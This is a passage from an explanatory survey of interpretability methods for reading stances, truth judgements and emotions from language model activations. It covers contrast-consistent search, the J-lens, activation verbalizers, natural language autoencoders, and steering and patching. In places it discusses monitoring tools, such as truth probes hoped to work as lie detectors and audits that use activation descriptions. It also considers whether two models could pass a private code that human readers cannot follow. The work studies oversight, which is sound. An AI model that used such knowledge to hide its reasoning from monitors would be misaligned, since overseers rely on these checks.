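The two main axes along which the 171 vectors differed are familiar from psychology. The first ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (pleasantness). The second ran from calm to agitated and correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. Both correlations cover only the 45 emotions for which older human ratings were available. The vector for "guilty" raised the probability of words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by steering it with some of the vectors,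 which is evidence that the model uses them.

For anyone interested in consistency, the most important finding is that these readings are local. As Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, summarises it, the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the present context, and the study found no persistent emotional state. Suppose a user describes a frightening accident and then asks for a soup recipe. The score for "afraid" should be high during the story and fall once the recipe begins, and the fall would not mean that the model had calmed down. A probe of this kind can be perfectly reliable and still give very different readings within one conversation. (Peiris also argues that the vectors may really encode types of situation, a dispute that arose over how to read emotion probes in a system card.)

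The vectors have a similar arrangement in another model. Hollowell had Claude write a new set of stories to the same design but took the activations from the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with no training as an assistant. The first axis accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude, and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but it appeared only in the later layers and disappeared when Hollowell recomputed the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone, so he doesn't count arousal as replicated. Since this version of Gemma had no assistant character, the arrangement can't depend on one and could come simply from predicting human writing.

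The individual readings are messier than the overall arrangement. At least 52% of Gemma's vectors responded most strongly to tokens that carry no concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that name only 6.1% of the time. The highest reading in a text therefore doesn't reliably show where the emotion occurs.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the procedure with two smaller models and found that a rule like "read at two thirds of the depth" doesn't carry over. Valence was strongest at layer 13 or 16 of 42 in Gemma-4-E4B, depending on which stories they used, and with one set it had almost vanished by layer 18. In Apertus-8B it was close to absent in the first half of the network and appeared only in the second. The choice of stories mattered even more for arousal. With stories written by Apertus, the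 correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model, but with stories written by Gemma it reached 0.45 and 0.41. A researcher who had only the first set might have concluded that the models barely represent arousal.

### The stance of a text and the stance of its reader

The US central bank publishes a statement after each meeting of its interest-rate committee. Investors call a statement hawkish if it points to higher interest rates and dovish if it points to lower ones. *Mind the Shift* (Tang and Yang, 2026) decoded this stance from the activations of four language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The stance is the committee's, and a model may represent it accurately without having any attitude of its own towards interest rates.

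Their method needs no labels for training. A statement that expects one rate rise is hawkish taken alone, but it is a dovish move if the previous statement expected several. Tang and Yang gave the model each statement separately, and also together with the one before it. They trained one direction to score the single statement (s) and another to score the change (d), and required the two to agree:

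loss = [(s(now) − s(previous)) − α · tanh(d/τ)]²

Here α and τ set the scale, and tanh keeps extreme changes from dominating. A second term pushes the scores away from the middle. Training doesn't determine which end of the scale is hawkish, so afterwards they ran a few clearly hawkish and dovish sentences through the probe and reversed the sign if necessary.

The method agreed with experts on up to 71.1% of individual sentences, compared with 61.5% for an ordinary probe trained with labels on the same model. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/83, so the test apparently consisted of 83 sentences and the gap is eight sentences. The scores also correlated with consumer-price inflation, at 0.62 in the best model. Within each of four periods of monetary policy, the correlation was only between 0.08 and 0.35, so much of the overall correlation must come from differences between periods.

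The same distinction applies to the political probes and to many emotion probes. Their labels describe a politician, a tweet or a character in a story, so nothing in the training directs the probe towards the model's own attitude, if it has one. Decoding the model's stance requires labels that come from the model itself. For example, a researcher could record which of two tasks the model chooses and train a probe to predict that choice, as studies of task preferences do.

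### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are also a problem when nobody knows the right answers, or when a model may contain information that the people checking it lack. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with a logical constraint. A claim and its negation can't both be true, so a probe for truth should give them opposite values.

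CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher records the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two sets is the last word, so she subtracts from each activation the average of its own set. Then she trains a linear probe that gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true, by minimising

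loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is there because a probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
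| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the pair in the first row gives 0.85 for "yes". The last row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group is "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the assignment with the higher accuracy, which requires a small amount of label information.

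On ten datasets, contrast-consistent search (CCS) had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on the labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, to mislead the models, hardly affected most of them. But the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. The decoded stance held steady while the expressed stance changed, and this pattern makes people hope for a lie detector.

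### Which feature the search finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the logical demand, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others, has zero loss, because the two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express this property or that training would find it, but it does mean that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found knowledge.

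Training tends to find whatever feature stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. A substantial share of its training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods that look for the main differences in the activations, and impose no logical constraint, gave similar results. This suggests that CCS's results came mostly from the contrasting pairs.

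A second experiment is closer to real use. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen her opinions at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to state her opinion more emphatically to get an equally clear result. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, which affected her answers about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs still learned her answers.

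Alice's opinions are as consistent under negation as anyone's, so a test of consistency can't exclude them. Herrmann and Levinstein saw this weakness in coherence as a condition for belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to affect later unsupervised methods too, because a model that can simulate people will contain many coherent sets of opinions besides any of its own.

Later papers fixed parts of the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) first sorts the activations into clusters and uses the clusters to normalise them, which is meant to remove prominent distractions such as the added word. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites the search as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, and training runs no longer disagree because the result doesn't depend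 on a random start. The probe can still detect the wrong thing, however.

### Measuring contradictions between opposed claims

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, kept CCS and added a check on how it treats opposed claims. They paired a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", and added "Yes" and "No" to each. The probe therefore gives four values, a⁺ and a⁻ for the safe statement and b⁺ and b⁻ for the harmful one. If the probe reads a coherent view, accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so that a⁺ is close to b⁻ and a⁻ is close to b⁺. Two numbers measure this:

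Polar Consistency = ½ [(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − b⁺) × sign(b⁻ − a⁻)

Contradiction Index = a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻

In one of their examples, a⁺ = 0.92, a⁻ = 0.08, b⁺ = 0.11 and b⁻ = 0.89. Polar Consistency, which should be close to zero despite its name, is then ½ (0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.001. The Contradiction Index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17. In a second example, the probe accepts both statements, with a⁺ = 0.85 and b⁺ = 0.88, and the Contradiction Index rises to 0.77.

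Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models of 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, both measures were nearly the same whether the harmful statement was a direct negation of the safe one or an independent sentence, with average differences of 0.03 for Polar Consistency and 0.07 for the Contradiction Index. When they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the differences grew to 0.27 and 0.32. "Not" was about equally common in safe and harmful statements, so the probe couldn't have told them apart just by spotting the word. Instruction-trained models were more coherent than those without such training. The probe rarely separated the statements in models below 2 billion parameters, reaching 62.5% accuracy in only 19% of their layers, compared with 52% of the layers in larger models.

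The larger models' results are still modest. In layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The two measures don't show whether a model leans towards the safe or the harmful claims, since a model that coherently accepted the harmful ones would do equally well on both. Distinguishing these cases requires labels, because CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe's output means "true".

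### What word vectors and output confidence already explain

A probe may succeed because the words in the text already indicate the answer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur near. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". He represented a story without using a language model, by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

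Sofroniew and colleagues hadn't released their stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. He built the emotion vectors in nearly the same way and tested them on held-out topics. The vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of the twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Forbidding a story to name its emotion removes little of the information about which emotion it is, because a story about despair still contains words like "arrest" and "alone". Even the vector for the emotion's name, which used no training stories, gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

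Hollowell ran a similar check inside Gemma by averaging the model's embeddings for the words of the stories before any layer had processed them. The main axis already correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the layer he used for the main results. The correlations for arousal were 0.18 and 0.67, so the network has to compute arousal in its layers.

Language models also beat the word vectors on a set of sentences about pain, where Barenholtz got an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 with word vectors and the activations of 25 language models had given 0.91 to 1.00. The word vectors were poor at telling pain from intense pleasure (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 models could do. His results therefore show only that decoding an emotion from a story is weak evidence that a model represents it, because the story's vocabulary would be enough to decode it. They don't show that models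 lack representations of emotion. He considers the original study's steering results stronger evidence, along with its scenarios in which a single quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same.

A probe can also repeat what the model's output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes that estimate, at each token of a text, how badly the model will predict the next one. A much simpler monitor uses the probability of the model's top choice, since a low value suggests that the prediction is uncertain. To find out what the probe adds, Carmichael measured how well its estimates correlated with the actual error after controlling for output confidence and the length of the activation vector.

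In GPT-2, this reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, ranging from 44% to 76%. Accounting for how the probability was spread over all possible tokens reduced GPT-2's correlation further, to 0.211. In some models, including the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, hardly any signal remained.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over to truth probes, because predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article is different from holding a claim true, but the same control can be used. Before concluding that a truth probe reveals a hidden judgement, a researcher can ask the model whether the claim is true, record the probability it gives to "yes", and check whether the probe adds any information beyond that probability. Carmichael's probes did add information in the models that kept some signal. On question-answering tasks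 he hadn't trained them for, they caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence monitor missed, while flagging 20% of the cases.

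## Methods that turn activations into words

A probe trained only on labels for true and false claims can't show whether the model also represented the user as a beginner or the conversation as a possible test. Four methods are less restricted because they give their readings in words. The logit lens and the J-lens score an activation against every token in the model's vocabulary. LatentQA lets the researcher ask any question about an activation, and a natural language autoencoder describes the activation without a question.

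### The logit lens

After the last layer L, a model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

output = softmax(W · norm(h(L, p)))

Here norm rescales the vector. The logit lens applies the same formula to the stream from an earlier layer, h(ℓ, p). It requires one activation vector and no training, and it produces a ranked list of tokens. In the Sydney case, "Canberra" might appear near the top of the list halfway through the model's layers, even though the model goes on to write "Sydney".

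The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer ℓ as in the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where few layers remain, but less so in earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the method on a prompt where the model had to infer "Mars" as an intermediate step to the answer "red". In the upper layers, the lists it produced included "Mars" and "red". Below 58% of the model's depth, they contained fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

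An earlier fix, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to make the list match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which rewards anticipating the answer. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards instead of the intermediate step.

### Deriving the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, calculated a correction from the model itself instead of training one. They started from what a small change to an activation does to the output. Write z(p′) for the final-layer stream at position p′, which is either p or a later position. If one adds a small vector δ to h(ℓ, p), then

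change in z(p′) ≈ [∂z(p′)/∂h(ℓ, p)] · δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of z(p′) changes with the j-th number of h(ℓ, p).

The slopes differ from prompt to prompt. A direction connected with Canberra might promote "Australia" where the text asks for a country, and "city" where it asks what kind of place Canberra is. To keep only the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the slopes over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, over the positions p in each passage, and over every p′ from p onwards:

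J(ℓ) = average of ∂z(p′)/∂h(ℓ, p)

J-lens readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, p)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, the J-lens corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers on a vector. Because that average includes later positions, a word can rank high if the model would tend to use it later, even if it isn't the next word.

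Suppose streams have only two numbers, W uses the first to score "false" and the second to score "capital", and an early activation is (0, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "false" a score of 0 and "capital" a score of 3. Now suppose the later layers typically turn each unit of the second number into two units of the first and half a unit of the second. Then J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, p) = (6, 1.5), so "false" scores higher than "capital".

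Each token has its own direction, which is the matching row of W · J(ℓ). The token's score before rescaling is the dot product of that direction with the activation. The J-lens therefore amounts to one linear probe per token, but it needs no labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model needed. The J-lens found that concept most reliably in all six sets, although it was only modestly better than the logit lens in two.

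The J-lens assumes that slopes, which describe small changes, are a fair guide to what a whole activation does. It also assumes that each concept has a one-token name, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. Its output is a list of words with no grammar to relate them, so a list with "false", "Sydney" and "capital" could come from a model that rejects the user's claim or from one that expects the user to reject it. Such a list identifies neither the proposition nor the attitude towards it, and Chalmers requires an interpretation to identify both.

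### What a model can report and reason with

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain's specialised processes mostly run separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to look for something with the same function in Claude models, but took no position on whether the models have experiences.

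The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding a few J-lens directions with positive weights. When each activation was approximated by a vector from this set, about 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together, these directions explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. If the model uses this small part to report and reason, changing it should affect the model's reports and reasoning much more than changing the rest.

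To test how the model reports its thoughts, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby. To test reasoning, they asked questions that require an unstated middle step. For example, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

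These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because any direction that encodes rugby might have worked. So the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the report test and usually 10–15% in the reasoning test.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the five likeliest outputs | Reasoning: new answer is the likeliest output |
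|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

Part of this difference is expected, because the J-lens picks out directions by their average effect on output words, so a swap along them should affect those words more than a swap elsewhere. Tasks that the swap doesn't affect are better evidence. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was evident but never named, and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

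"Spanish" ranked high in the readout in all of these tasks, including the ones where swapping it changed nothing. Like a probe, the J-lens can pick up information that the model isn't using for the task. It can also miss information that the model has and uses, if the prompt doesn't require the model to report it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

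Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position gave a similar division. Over the widest range of layers, the removal reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on translation and summarisation fell below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

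In another experiment, the J-lens showed a stance that conflicted with the model's words. Sonnet 4.5 first gave its preferences between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. The researchers then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after that choice, the token "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, far more strongly than when they had chosen its preferred option or made it state a wrong fact. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. "BUT" suggests an objection but doesn't show what the objection is.

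A lens reading taken on a user's message may reflect the assistant's reaction as well as the text itself. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the lens's top words a little later in the same message included "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the base version of the model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels". Chat training apparently makes the assistant's reaction appear while the model is still reading the user's text.

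All these results come from Claude models. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that example doesn't test the claims about report and reasoning.

### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA lets a researcher ask a second language model, the verbalizer, whether the target model believes the user or is merely going along, which a list of words can't settle. The verbalizer receives the target model's activations in place of its text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Pan and colleagues developed. This version takes the activations of all the tokens at one layer of the target model and inserts them into the first layer of the verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target. The verbalizer also receives the question and answers it in ordinary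 sentences.

Training requires questions whose answers are known. Pan and colleagues got them by giving the target an instruction and then asking about its effects. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reproduce an example in which a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics, and then asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas. The question for the verbalizer is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Training adjusts the verbalizer to make such answers more probable:

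loss = −log P(correct answer | question, activations)

The verbalizer thus learns to recover what a prompt told the target to do. A researcher who asks about a stance that no prompt prescribed must assume that this skill carries over and that the verbalizer gets its answer from the activations rather than guessing it from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several such verbalizers, also known as activation oracles, and found reasons to doubt both assumptions. Simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One verbalizer, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

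One way to limit guessing is to restrict the information used to produce an answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to compress the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. A researcher can then at least check whether the list supports the answer.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

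A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h, in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, receives the description and tries to produce h again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise

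loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce its reconstruction error. It can't adjust the verbalizer the same way, because the error can't be passed back through the words the verbalizer writes. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty keeps the descriptions close to ordinary language.

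The loss does not require descriptions to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. After this stage the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method assumes that a text good enough to rebuild the activation also gives a human reader a correct idea of what the activation contains.

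A description could satisfy the loss and still break this assumption if the two models shared a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs of the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. These changes should disrupt a code that depended on particular words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly. They also ran five tests with known answers on autoencoders for three Claude models, and the descriptions generally became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model that simply read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful mainly for comparing autoencoders.

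The main weakness is that the descriptions often make false claims about the text, and training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that the text never named. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a reliable check on single claims. Readers can check claims about the text by comparing them with it, but they can't check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" that way. Anthropic has nonetheless used such descriptions in audits.

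### Whether a description only restates the input

A model computes its activations from text the researcher already has, so a fluent description of them may tell her only what was in the prompt and what any capable model would infer from it. Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested for such information in the outputs of verbalizers trained on LatentQA and of Patchscopes, an untrained method that inserts an activation into a new prompt.

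In the first test, as in earlier papers, the verbalizer had to complete facts such as the currency of the United States. As a control, the same model received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the control got 64% right on average, the LatentQA verbalizer 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. Success on such a test therefore can't show whether the verbalizers found anything in the activations besides the text. The results don't mean that the verbalizers ignored the activations, which were their only source for the text.

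Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could work by recovering the input text. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer-15 activations, then gave its imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, this method also got 64% right. It did better than the LatentQA verbalizer on a food's country of origin (59% against 45%) and worse on an athlete's sport (76% against 84%).

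The third experiment gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. Li and colleagues made up people with a country, a favourite sport and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes could be guessed from the names, the LatentQA verbalizer got 72% of the countries right. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell from 29% to 8% for sports and from 42% to 1% for board games. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When both the people and the attributes were pure fantasy, every verbalizer scored zero.

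The activations did contain some of the missing information. On a larger set of fantasy people, a simple linear probe got 25% right, compared with 10% by chance, while the verbalizers got none right, even after one of them had trained on biographies of the same kind. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe chose from at most ten labels and the verbalizers had to write the answer themselves. Even so, a verbalizer that falls back on its own knowledge is a serious problem for anyone decoding stances. In the Sydney case, it could recover the user's claim from the activations, combine it with its own knowledge that the capital is Canberra, and write that the model recognises the error. It would write the same description whether or not the target had registered the error.

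*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features encode and which parts of an input influence the output, using established interpretability methods to determine the right answers. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did. General knowledge alone doesn't explain this, but the advantage could still come partly from the format, since a copy of a model uses the same activation directions to represent the same concepts. Li and colleagues found that format matters a great deal. When Ministral read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79% when Llama read its own.

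### How far reconstruction answers the objection

Li and colleagues didn't test autoencoders, whose training includes a check that LatentQA lacks. A description scores well only if another model can rebuild the activation from it, so a plausible guess that doesn't fit the activation should score worse. But a verbalizer could in principle also score well by copying out the prompt, because the reconstructor starts out as the same layers that computed the activation from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find descriptions that quoted whole sentences. Their training texts were too long for a description to copy in full, and they suggest that under this limit, describing the model's processing may give a better score. This is a conjecture, because the loss doesn't distinguish between copying the text and describing the processing.

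Editing a description gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, in which a man saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, though the text had not. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with its rhymes and the carrots. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

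In a second case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. Both edits show that the descriptions connect to something the model uses. But the reward was already in the prompt, so the second edit doesn't reveal anything the model added. The rabbit wasn't in the prompt, but a verbalizer could have guessed it from the first line alone.

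In a harder test, on competition mathematics, descriptions from publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B didn't permit better reconstructions than guesses based on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the guesses after seeing the problem statements and some sample descriptions, but no activations. The best of ten guesses led to reconstructions as good as the real description's. The autoencoders also failed to capture small differences. When only a price differed between versions of a problem, the average of the versions' activations was closer to each activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was. The larger autoencoders for Claude might do better.

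### Predicting the model's answers

If a verbalizer can read what a model is about to do, it should be able to predict the model's answer, which is easy to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports this test with a question-answering verbalizer. The verbalizer predicted whether the model would answer A or B from the activations just before the response. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. On arithmetic problems, it output numbers unrelated to the problem.

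Autoencoders did somewhat better on the mathematics problems, where the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On the 123 easiest problems, 84% of Gemma's correct answers appeared in the description from just before the answer, but only 42% stood out from the other numbers listed. Of its 78 wrong answers, 47% appeared and none stood out. For Llama, 44% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones stood out.

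The readings came from about two thirds of the way through each model's layers, so the model may not have computed some of the answers yet. Correct answers are also easier to predict without reading them from the activations, because a verbalizer that has recovered the problem can try to solve it. Wrong answers are a better test because the verbalizer has to find what this particular model is about to do. A user's false claim presents the same difficulty, because the researcher wants to know what the model made of the claim, not what a well-informed reader would. Even a correct description of what the model took into account may not show this. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, by jaisood, found that autoencoder descriptions could name an influence on the model without revealing whether it had changed the outcome.

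## Interventions that test whether the model uses the decoded direction

A probe can pick up information that has no effect on the model's answer, such as a fact that attention heads have copied into the residual stream because it helps with a later token. To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

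### Why decodable information can go unused

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and both are 1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false. The later layers use only the first number to choose the answer. A probe that reads only the second number, with w = (0, 1), is always right, but changing that number does not affect the answer. A probe with w = (1, 3) is also always right, and adding this w to the activations can change the answer. Only the change to the first number has this effect, even though the second number contributes three quarters of the probe's score.

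*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but these activations had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A plausible explanation is that by the final layers, attention no longer passes the count to the token from which the model answers.

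Truth probes for language models may resemble the second probe in the toy example. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one on Gemma-2-9B while the model was told to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe thus reads some features that the model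 uses and many that affect its answers less.

### Steering and patching, step by step

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the standard recipe for steering, using a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To get a direction for impatience, a researcher makes two copies of the question, one ending in the impatient answer and the other in the patient one. She records the stream at the answer letter in a middle layer and subtracts the patient vector from the impatient one. The average of these differences over 250 questions is the steering vector s. She then gives the model a new question, without an answer, and changes its activations at that layer as it runs:

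h(ℓ, p) → h(ℓ, p) + λs

Here λ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative λ reverses its direction. The later layers then use the changed vector. To measure the effect, she subtracts the model's score for the patient answer from its score for the impatient one, and compares this difference with and without steering. Steering with a probe's direction works the same way, with w in place of s.

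Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher asks the model whether "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true and stores the activations. She asks the same about the Sydney sentence and notes the answer. Then she runs the Sydney sentence again but replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at layer 20 and the last token, with the stored one from the Canberra run. If the model now answers that the Sydney sentence is true, the copied activation was enough to change the answer. Repeating this at each layer shows where the swap has this effect. Patching inserts a vector the model computed, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength. But that vector contains all the information encoded at that point, so patching is a poor test of any single direction.

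Both tests show what is enough to change an answer. Finding out whether the model needs a direction takes a third test, in which the researcher removes it:

h → h − (w · h)w

where w has length 1. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with using removal in this way, and Tiwari and colleagues cite their main result, that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the model's performance depends on it.

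### From task choices to a preference vector

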